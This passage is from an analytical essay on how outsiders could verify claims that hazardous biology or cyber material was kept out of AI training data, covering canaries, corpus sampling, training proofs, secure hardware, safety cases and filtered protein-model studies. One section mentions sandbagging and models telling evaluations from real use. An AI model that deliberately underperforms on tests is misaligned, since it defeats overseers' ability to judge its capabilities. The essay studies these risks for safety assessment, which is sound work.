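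Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text: the model reproducing a long passage that it would be very unlikely to produce otherwise, a watermark that the owner added before publication, and a canary, which is a random string planted in a document. Suppose a journal prints a random nine-digit number in each paper, and an auditor later compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to all the other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the paper, the true number is no more likely to rank first than any other, so its chance of ranking first is at most one in a billion. In general, the chance that a canary the model never trained on ranks among the top k of N possible strings is at most k/N.

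This evidence can prove that a document was present, but not that it was left out. If the journal's number ranks somewhere in the middle, the developer may have left the paper out, or the developer's pipeline may have stripped the number while cleaning the text. Later training may also have erased what the model learned of the number. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted in the first 4,000 training steps kept at most about a fifth of their peak effect by the end of the stage.

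### Different data, same weights

Even with access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), an outsider could not verify what was left out of the training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can produce the same weights. The paper concerns companies' claims to have removed the influence of someone's data from a model, but the result also applies to data that a company claims never to have used.

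This is possible because developers usually adjust a model using a small batch of documents at a time, averaging the changes computed from each document. If a model has a single weight, a batch with changes of 2 and 4 leaves it with the same weight as a batch with changes of 1 and 5, because both average 3. Thudi and colleagues searched for such substitute batches and found them for standard models and datasets, allowing for a small error of the kind that computing hardware introduces anyway.

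A dishonest developer could forge a training log by replacing every batch that contained a virology paper with a harmless batch that has nearly the same effect on the model's weights. Each step in the log would still check out. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a record of the weights throughout training cannot formally prove that certain data was absent. A developer can show only that it followed a particular procedure, and only if outsiders can examine that procedure.

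It is unclear whether anyone could forge the log of a training run on trillions of tokens. The result also matters less for safety than for privacy, since two models with identical weights are equally dangerous whatever data produced them. But it means that no one can certify from the weights alone that data was left out, and that a log is weak evidence unless something stops the developer from choosing the batches afterwards.

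### Searching and sampling the corpus

An outsider with access to the corpus can search it for documents already known to be hazardous. Banaei and colleagues ran a similar search to make sure the documents they inserted were new to the model. They compared their candidates with all of OLMo 2's published pretraining and midtraining data, about 9 terabytes, and discarded 156 that shared a passage of at least 40 words with it. A biosecurity group could do the same with a list of dangerous papers, though it would find only close copies of those papers.

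To estimate how many other hazardous documents remain, an auditor can read a random sample. If a fraction p of the corpus is hazardous, a randomly chosen document is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such documents are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When the whole sample is clean, the auditor can reject any value of p that would have made this very unlikely, by convention less than 5 percent. The largest value that remains plausible satisfies

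(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. A clean sample of n documents therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the hazardous share is below about 3/n.

An auditor who reads 4,000 documents and finds nothing hazardous can estimate that less than 0.075 percent of the corpus is hazardous. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, up to 7.5 million could still be hazardous.

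| Documents read, all harmless | Upper limit on the hazardous share | Hazardous documents still possible in 10 billion | Reading time for one person at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 7.5 million | 8 working days |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 5,000 | 50 years |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 100 | 2,500 years |

In the earlier example, a filter with 95 percent recall left 5,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of this size. Fifty specialists could read a sample of 6 million documents in a year, which a large company could afford. But if 5,000 hazardous documents remained in the corpus, the sample would contain three of them on average and very probably at least one. The auditor could expect to confirm a limit of 5,000 only if the corpus contained considerably fewer hazardous documents than that.

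The calculation assumes that the readers recognise every hazardous document. If they miss one in five, the limit rises by a quarter. The auditor also has to choose the sample, since a developer could pick documents it knew to be harmless.

Sampling is more informative for a smaller collection. If the auditor sets aside the million documents that look most like biology and reads a sample of 30,000 without finding a hazard, that would put an upper bound of about 100 on the hazardous documents in that million. The check would miss any protocol among the other 9.999 billion documents.

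China already prescribes sampling for training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, requires providers to filter all training data before using it. They must also sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, and reject it if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Under the reference assessment methods in an appendix, assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, and at least 96 percent must pass. They also check at least 10 percent of the data with software such as keyword lists and classifiers, and at least 98 percent of that must pass.

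A 96 percent pass rate allows 160 failures in a sample of 4,000. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, the same rate would allow 400 million. That threshold might be adequate for content whose harm comes from its volume, such as insults, but even a few working weapons protocols could be too many.

The standard is also about different content. Its list of 31 risks begins with incitement to subvert state power and includes pornography, many kinds of discrimination, intellectual property infringement and privacy breaches. The list includes the promotion of terrorism but does not name knowledge about weapons. An assessor might fail a bomb-making manual for endangering national security, but would very probably pass the lawful virology paper. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial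 Intelligence Pre-Training*, with a note that the Chinese definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

China's standard specifies how many items assessors should read and what result they should require, while the European template specifies neither. The AI Office can arguably request data samples from providers, so it could use the same method with a list of weapons-related content and a far stricter threshold.

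### Linking the corpus to the model

An auditor who samples a corpus learns nothing about data that the developer kept back. The most direct way to find out whether the corpus produced the model is to repeat the training. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Hardware noise also prevents two runs from ending with exactly the same weights. They propose a cheaper procedure, called proof of training data:

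1. The developer computes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of every document and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals.
3. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the saved copies.
4. The verifier recomputes the seed, then tests whether each saved copy is unusually familiar with the documents it had supposedly just trained on. Models briefly overfit to recent data, so a made-up record should fail.
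5. The verifier repeats the training between a few of the saved copies and compares the results.

The seed makes it hard to forge a log, because changing a single document would scramble the order of all the others. Running the new tests on 1 percent of the data takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, and repeating parts of the training takes more. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on a model with 124 million parameters and tested the familiarity effect on public models with up to 1 billion.

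The procedure is weakest against small amounts of undeclared data, which are the main worry with hazardous content. The familiarity test cannot detect undeclared documents because the verifier does not know which ones to try. Repeating part of the training can reveal them, and in the experiments it exposed a 5 percent addition to a single segment. However, Choi and colleagues concede that their procedure would miss a modest amount of data added to only a few segments. Five thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each total 50 million tokens, less than a thousandth of 1 percent of a 6-trillion-token corpus.

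The procedure also does not work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data does not exist until training begins. And the verifier has to see the developer's data and weights, which few companies would show to anyone but a regulator.

Developers can also sign their records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims that link dataset identifiers, the code version and the training settings to a specific model file. A customer can then confirm that the record belongs to the model they downloaded, but the signature does not show that the record is true.

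Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add checks during training. At every step, software running alongside the training program stores fingerprints of the batch of data and of the weights before and after. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change an entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check whether the declared data produced the recorded change in the weights. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2 billion, the system made training take at most 19 percent longer and use at most 11 percent more memory.

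These records come closest to a direct check of an exclusion claim, because a verifier can look up whether a given text went into training. According to Liu and Sharma, they can show that test items were absent even if the developer keeps its training data private and releases only the weights and those items. A biosecurity body might look up its own list of dangerous papers the same way. Like other fingerprint searches, though, the lookup would presumably miss paraphrases and translations.

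Repeating random steps catches a dishonest developer only some of the time. If the software repeats 1 percent of steps, a developer would have to falsify about 300 steps before the software had a 95 percent chance of catching one, by the same arithmetic as for sampling documents. At 2 million tokens per step, roughly the rate in OLMo 2's midtraining, the 5,000 papers would fill only 25 steps, and the chance of catching any of them would be about 22 percent. Repeating more steps would improve the odds but require more computation. The signing software also runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it.

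### Certificates from secure hardware

Special chips could make that assumption safer. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of hardware that can certify which code it is running and that nothing has interfered with the computation. A developer would load the training code and the fingerprinted corpus into this area and train the model there. The chip would then sign a certificate linking both to the finished weights, and a verifier would check the signature without seeing the data.

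*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies scale as the main obstacle. According to the paper, the secure modes of AI chips do not yet support work spread across several chips, while leading developers train on hundreds or thousands. The method would therefore work only for models small enough to train on a single chip. Nobody appears to have trained a leading model this way, so the cost at that scale is unknown. Verifiers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, a limitation that *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges in its own scheme for running safety tests on secure hardware.

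A certificate for one training run does not show what else a company did with its chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests certifying every job in a data centre until the certified work adds up to the chips' full capacity. This could show that no large undeclared run took place, but a short one would be much harder to rule out. Training on 50 million extra tokens takes roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed for 6 trillion, so the certified work would have to match the chips' capacity almost exactly.

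### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove how it trained a model, a developer first publishes a short code that commits it to a particular dataset and starting weights without revealing them. It then trains the model and proves that it calculated each step correctly from the committed data. *zkDL* (2023) was an early system of this kind. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that developers can combine the proofs for all the steps into a single certificate, which a verifier can check without seeing the data or trusting a chip manufacturer.

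Proving each training step gives the strongest guarantee of any of these methods, but it takes too long for large models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. OLMo 2's midtraining stage has 23,852 steps, so at that speed the proofs would take over eight months, and longer for a larger network. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes less than a second per step, but for a network with only 10 million parameters.

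*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on, as LoRA does. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for fine-tuning that also cover where the data came from. Such proofs would help a company show that it had added nothing hazardous to someone else's model, but they would not cover the base model's pretraining data.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation required by proving something different. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations involved took 131 seconds, and the auditor's check took less than half a second. The proof does not establish which data produced the model. An auditor could use the method to measure how well the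 model predicts the virology paper, but this is membership inference again, with the same errors.

### Someone still has to classify the documents

Even if one of these methods perfectly identified the 10 billion documents used to train a model, an auditor would not know whether any were hazardous. Proofs of training usually take the committed dataset as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that the data's authenticity must be established separately, such as through trusted sources or additional proofs, but authentic documents can still be hazardous.

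*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists a check for weapons-related data among the things AI chips might one day certify. A chip could certify only that a particular classifier ran on the data and what result it gave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a cryptographic equivalent called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the developer to apply a function of their choice, which could be a hazard classifier.

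The auditor could then be certain that the classifier had flagged nothing in the corpus. But if the classifier's recall were 95 percent, the 5,000 hazardous documents in the example would still be in the corpus. The proof would also take a long time to produce. Liang and colleagues needed at least 41 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with just over a billion parameters on 512 tokens. With a classifier of that size, one machine would need about 13,000 years to cover a single passage of that length from each of 10 billion documents. Smaller classifiers would take less time, but they might also miss more hazardous documents.

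Combining a commitment with sampling would be more practical. The developer would commit to its corpus, the auditor would then choose documents at random, and vetted specialists would read them in a secure room. The commitment would prevent the developer from swapping documents once it knew which ones the auditor had chosen. To pass or fail the virology paper, the specialists would still need to know which of Marshall and colleagues' tiers the developer had promised to exclude.

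## Whether a model without the data lacks the capability

Suppose specialists had inspected a committed corpus, secure hardware had certified that nothing else went into training, and every document in the excluded tier was missing. The developer would have established the first four premises of an exclusion claim, but would still have to show the fifth, that a model not trained on the material cannot do what the material describes.

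### How safety cases argue from inability

Safety researchers have worked out in some detail how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of serious harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, require the argument to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model's weights and removed every restriction. Their version has six steps:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists ways in which users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe.
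2. The team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a model would have to pass before it could carry out those plans. Answering basic questions about bioweapons could stand in for developing one.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it on examples of people doing them.
4. The developer shows that this fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
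5. The developer shows that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The developer shows that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as real attackers would be.

None of these steps requires any information about the training corpus. A developer that had lost all its data records could still complete them.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to cyber attacks. In one scenario, a model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The model passes the safety threshold if it cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The supporting evidence consists of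 test results, expert opinion on whether the tests resemble real attacks, and records showing that the evaluators tried hard enough, and none of it concerns data excluded from training.

A developer could add a claim about data to such an argument in several ways. The boldest would be to make it the main support, arguing that the model can't help anyone engineer a virus because it wasn't trained on text explaining how. The whole argument would then depend on the fifth premise.

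The developer could also treat exclusion as one safeguard among several. Clymer and colleagues come closest to this in an appendix on "unlearning". They suggest filtering dangerous facts out of the training data, or erasing them later, and then checking throughout deployment whether the model has relearned them. They class this as a control argument, which relies on continuing restrictions, and rate its maximum strength as weak to moderate. They say developers must combine it with other arguments because many harmful strategies, such as persuading people to help, do not depend on knowing particular facts.

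A more modest use of disclosure would be to support test results. Steps 4 and 5 are hard to establish by testing, since a model might fail a test only because the evaluators did not find the right way to ask. A model that never trained on the relevant papers is less likely to have hidden knowledge of them and may be harder to retrain. How much this adds to the test results depends on how easily the model can get the ability some other way.

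### Inferring what the filter removed

A model might work out a missing fact from the facts that remain. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between known cities and a place identified only by a label, such as City 50337. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, so no single statement revealed which city it was. The model then answered questions about the hidden city without writing out any reasoning. It named the right city (Paris, in this example) 56 percent of the time on average over five hidden cities, and it could often pick out the typical food of the place from the foods of neighbouring countries.

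In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on pairs of numbers produced by simple functions, and the model could then write definitions for most of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so the ability may grow as models improve.

But the model had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. It only had to attach a new label to a familiar city, which is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory method that its training data never described. It was also trained on about 5,000 statements relating to each hidden city, while any clues to a dangerous method would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. When the researchers removed the labels and asked the model to identify a mixture of two functions, it did better than chance but poorly in absolute terms. They concluded that the models of the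 time were unlikely to make such inferences in contexts that matter for safety.

Models also often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews studies of two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" Models can answer each step correctly and still get the whole question wrong. Sometimes a model retrieves the linking fact (here, the country) internally but doesn't use it.

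These failures are less reassuring for current models, which usually write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a model could work through a textbook chapter, a supplier's catalogue and an equipment guide one at a time. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that has passed a filter. The evidence does not show that a model could reconstruct the contents of a removed virology paper, but a developer would have to test for that before ruling it out.

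### Reading the material at run time

A user can also give the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when they had it. A novice might not know which paper to paste in, but a model with a search engine could look for it.

The developer could block dangerous searches and check what users paste. These precautions are sensible, but they would replace the inability argument with a control argument, which holds only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to any search tool.

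OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology, but according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it still gave the model a web browser when it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology. OpenAI reports that its safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" capability level. This is stronger evidence about the released model than a description of the filter, because it covers what an attacker could do with the model and the internet together.

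A model's tools can also change after release. On 29 September 2026, nearly four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Such agents may be able to do things for a user that a chatbot cannot, but any true statement about Astra's training corpus would have stayed true after the change.

### Restoring the ability with further training

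Someone could also train the model on the missing data. The clearest evidence comes from biological sequence models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They are a good test of the fifth premise because the other premises are easier to meet. Sequence databases label each entry with its source organism, so the excluded data is easy to define.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues review earlier tests of ESM3-open and Evo 2, whose developers excluded viral data from training. Excluding viral proteins substantially reduced ESM3-open's ability to predict the effects of mutations in them, with little loss on other proteins. Black and colleagues (2025), a team that included Maiwald, found that further training Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes improved some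 of its dual-use abilities. Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, avoided that problem by training both versions themselves. They followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of the entries. They tested the models on filling in hidden parts of a protein, ranking mutations by their effects, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch.

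The filter reduced performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins largely intact, and the loss grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. The filtered models thus improved about a third as much with size, presumably by applying what they had learned from the proteins of other organisms.

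When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families. This supports the assumption behind Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels, that data gives a model abilities closely related to its contents. However, the average drop does not reliably predict the drop for any particular virus. On the mutation test, the largest model's performance fell clearly for only one family, the retroviruses, and barely fell for some others.

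Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored almost all of their performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end graphics processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. It used less than half a percent of the computation of the model's original training, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

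Even permitted data restored some of the ability. Training a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in only non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

These results support the fifth premise for a model exactly as released, since the filtered models lacked some of the ability. They are strong evidence against an inability argument as Clymer and colleagues define it, because that argument must still hold after the model is modified. Their relevance to actual harm is less certain, because the tests measure predictions about viral proteins and no benchmark yet links such predictions to the risk of misuse. ESM-2 is also relatively weak on viral proteins, and the researchers trained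 each model only once.

For language models, the main obstacle may be gathering the training material. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would cost about 50 dollars in computing, but specialists had already chosen the papers for those attacks. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, already sorted, but an attacker who wants to teach a language model to plan a weapon has to find and assemble good teaching material. That may require the same expertise the attacker hoped to get from the model.

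### General skill instead of specific text

Some abilities may not depend on any particular documents. A software vulnerability is a mistake in code, and a model that can work out what a program does may also find where it does something its programmers didn't intend. Models also learn this skill from ordinary programming, so it could remain even if a developer deleted every published description of a hack from the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives hacking and cyber defence as an example of abilities so closely intertwined that filtering may not be able to limit one without the other.

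Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on recently disclosed vulnerabilities because the model might have seen the answers to older public tests during training. While working on these tasks, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. No filter could have removed descriptions of those two flaws from the training data, because no one had written any.

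This does not show that Astra could have done the same without security text in its training data. OpenAI has not said that it removed such text, and the data may have included thousands of accounts of similar flaws.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes any such skill to general improvements. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 gives much the same explanation. Both cards qualify this explanation with "likely", and neither describes excluding cyber material from the training data. Training data from an ordinary web crawl can include a great deal about hacking, even if none of the training is aimed at it.

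Training data still seems to matter somewhat, even for cyber. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests reported. In *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz partly attributes Opus 5's weakness in cyber and biological tasks to Anthropic "avoiding relevant training". But he suggests that the Mythos models are also larger, which could account for much of the difference.

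Data exclusion probably has a better chance of working in biology than in cybersecurity. A model can run an exploit on a test machine and learn within seconds whether it works, but a laboratory method depends on facts about living things that a model may not be able to work out by reasoning alone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some types of training data contribute disproportionately to potentially dangerous capabilities. If a small body of laboratory papers is one of these types, removing it could have a large effect.

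Filters select text by subject, which doesn't always match how much the text improves a dangerous capability. Rathi and Radford would ideally remove the tokens that directly improve such a capability, but they acknowledge that they trained their classifier to find tokens related to it in terms of knowledge. A history of a disease outbreak may be full of virology terms but teach no practical skills. A general guide to planning experiments and diagnosing their failures might help a would-be attacker a good deal without mentioning a pathogen.

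### What tests can show and what they can miss

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it has the capability, however carefully the developer filtered its training data. Tests cover every way the model might have gained the ability, including text the filter missed, inference, general skill and traits passed on by another model's output, and evaluators don't need to know which one was responsible.

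A failed test is harder to interpret. Evaluators may use poor prompts or give the model too few tools. Goemans and colleagues point out that a hostile state might have a private database of vulnerabilities and fine-tune a model on better examples than the evaluators had. They considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, very unlikely for the models of 2024, but later models have become better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much.

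A claim about data could help here. Suppose evaluators see a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their tests would reveal it four times out of five. If the model fails every test, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent

If good evidence of exclusion had already lowered the starting estimate to 3 percent, the same failed tests would lower it to about 0.6 percent. These invented numbers illustrate how the two kinds of evidence combine. If the tests would reveal the ability 99 times in 100, the chance that the model has it would be about 0.1 percent even without evidence of exclusion, so that evidence would add much less.

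The calculation assumes that the filter and the tests do not miss the same hazards, but they easily could. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from papers associated with the benchmark they also used to test the models. If a dangerous method falls outside that benchmark, the filter may leave it in the training data and the test may omit it, so the developer would have two reassuring results that do not address that method. An exclusion claim best supports a test result when different people have defined the hazard for the filter and for the test.

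Another way to account for hidden ability is a margin of safety, which Clymer and colleagues recommend. A developer demonstrates this margin by showing that the model fails even much easier versions of a dangerous task. Evaluators of biological models can also examine the model's internal layers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as its main test case because the model's developers deliberately excluded some data from its training. The paper measures the model's predictions before and after further training. It also trains simple programs called probes to read information about mutations and virulence from the internal layers, which can reveal information that the model's output does not show.

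### What the 2026 system cards rely on

The summaries of Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards report these judgements:

| Model | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as able to help make known weapons, but judged not to cross the threshold for novel ones | The most capable model Anthropic had evaluated at the time |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Limited help for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons; uncertain for experts | Significantly less capable than Mythos 5 |
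| Claude Opus 5 | The same two judgements as for Mythos 5, and no greater risk | Any skill likely comes from general improvements |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical |

The judgements on Anthropic's models rest mostly on tests and on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risks remained low given the company's current protections. According to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the card, the company judged that Mythos 5 fell short of helping with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, a finding that followed weeks of cyber testing. Notebookcheck reports that Astra's biological and chemical level stayed at High, one level below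 Critical.

None of these summaries cites the exclusion of hazardous data as a reason for its judgement. OpenAI mentions filters in some of its cards, but only when describing how it trained the model. Anthropic comes closest to a data-based argument when it says that Opus 5 was not specifically trained for cyber tasks, but it uses this to explain where the model's cyber skill came from.

Anthropic no longer relies on the argument that a model is unable to help with known weapons. It treats Opus 5 as capable of helping and applies protections instead. If the company had filtered weapons-related text out of the model's training data, that capability would mean either that the filter missed too much or that the model learned enough from other sources.

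*Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* predicted this development, with early safety cases relying on inability and later ones arguing that developers could keep dangerous capabilities from causing harm. Tests are also becoming less useful for showing inability. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the card for Mythos Preview, notes that the model had reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests, which left more to the company's judgement. When this happens, data exclusion is a poor substitute for the tests, because a model that scores near the maximum on tests of dangerous knowledge has probably learned some of it.

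### Open-weight and specialised models

A claim that hazardous data was excluded from training adds little for a leading model that people can use only through its developer. The developer can monitor requests, restrict risky subjects to vetted users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The model can probably also make up for some missing text by reasoning or searching.

The claim matters more for open-weight models, because few other protections survive once people have the weights. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take such a model offline after release, so its safety case needs more foresight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as a promising way to make these models more resistant to harmful tampering. A developer that had filtered carefully could reasonably argue that an attacker would need more time, data and skill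 to make the model dangerous, but it would have a much weaker case for saying that no attacker could do it. Its argument would also be much weaker if an equally capable unfiltered model were already available to download.

Exclusion claims are most attractive for specialised biological models, because their developers can define the missing data precisely and measure the effect of leaving it out. But these models are also small and often open-weight, and the missing sequences can usually be downloaded, so an attacker could train a model on them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the data. They see some promise in controlling data, because their models needed examples from a virus family to model it well. Bloomfield and colleagues propose giving only vetted scientists access to the most sensitive new data. This would make it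 harder for attackers to put back what a developer had left out, but it would not help with sequences that are already public.
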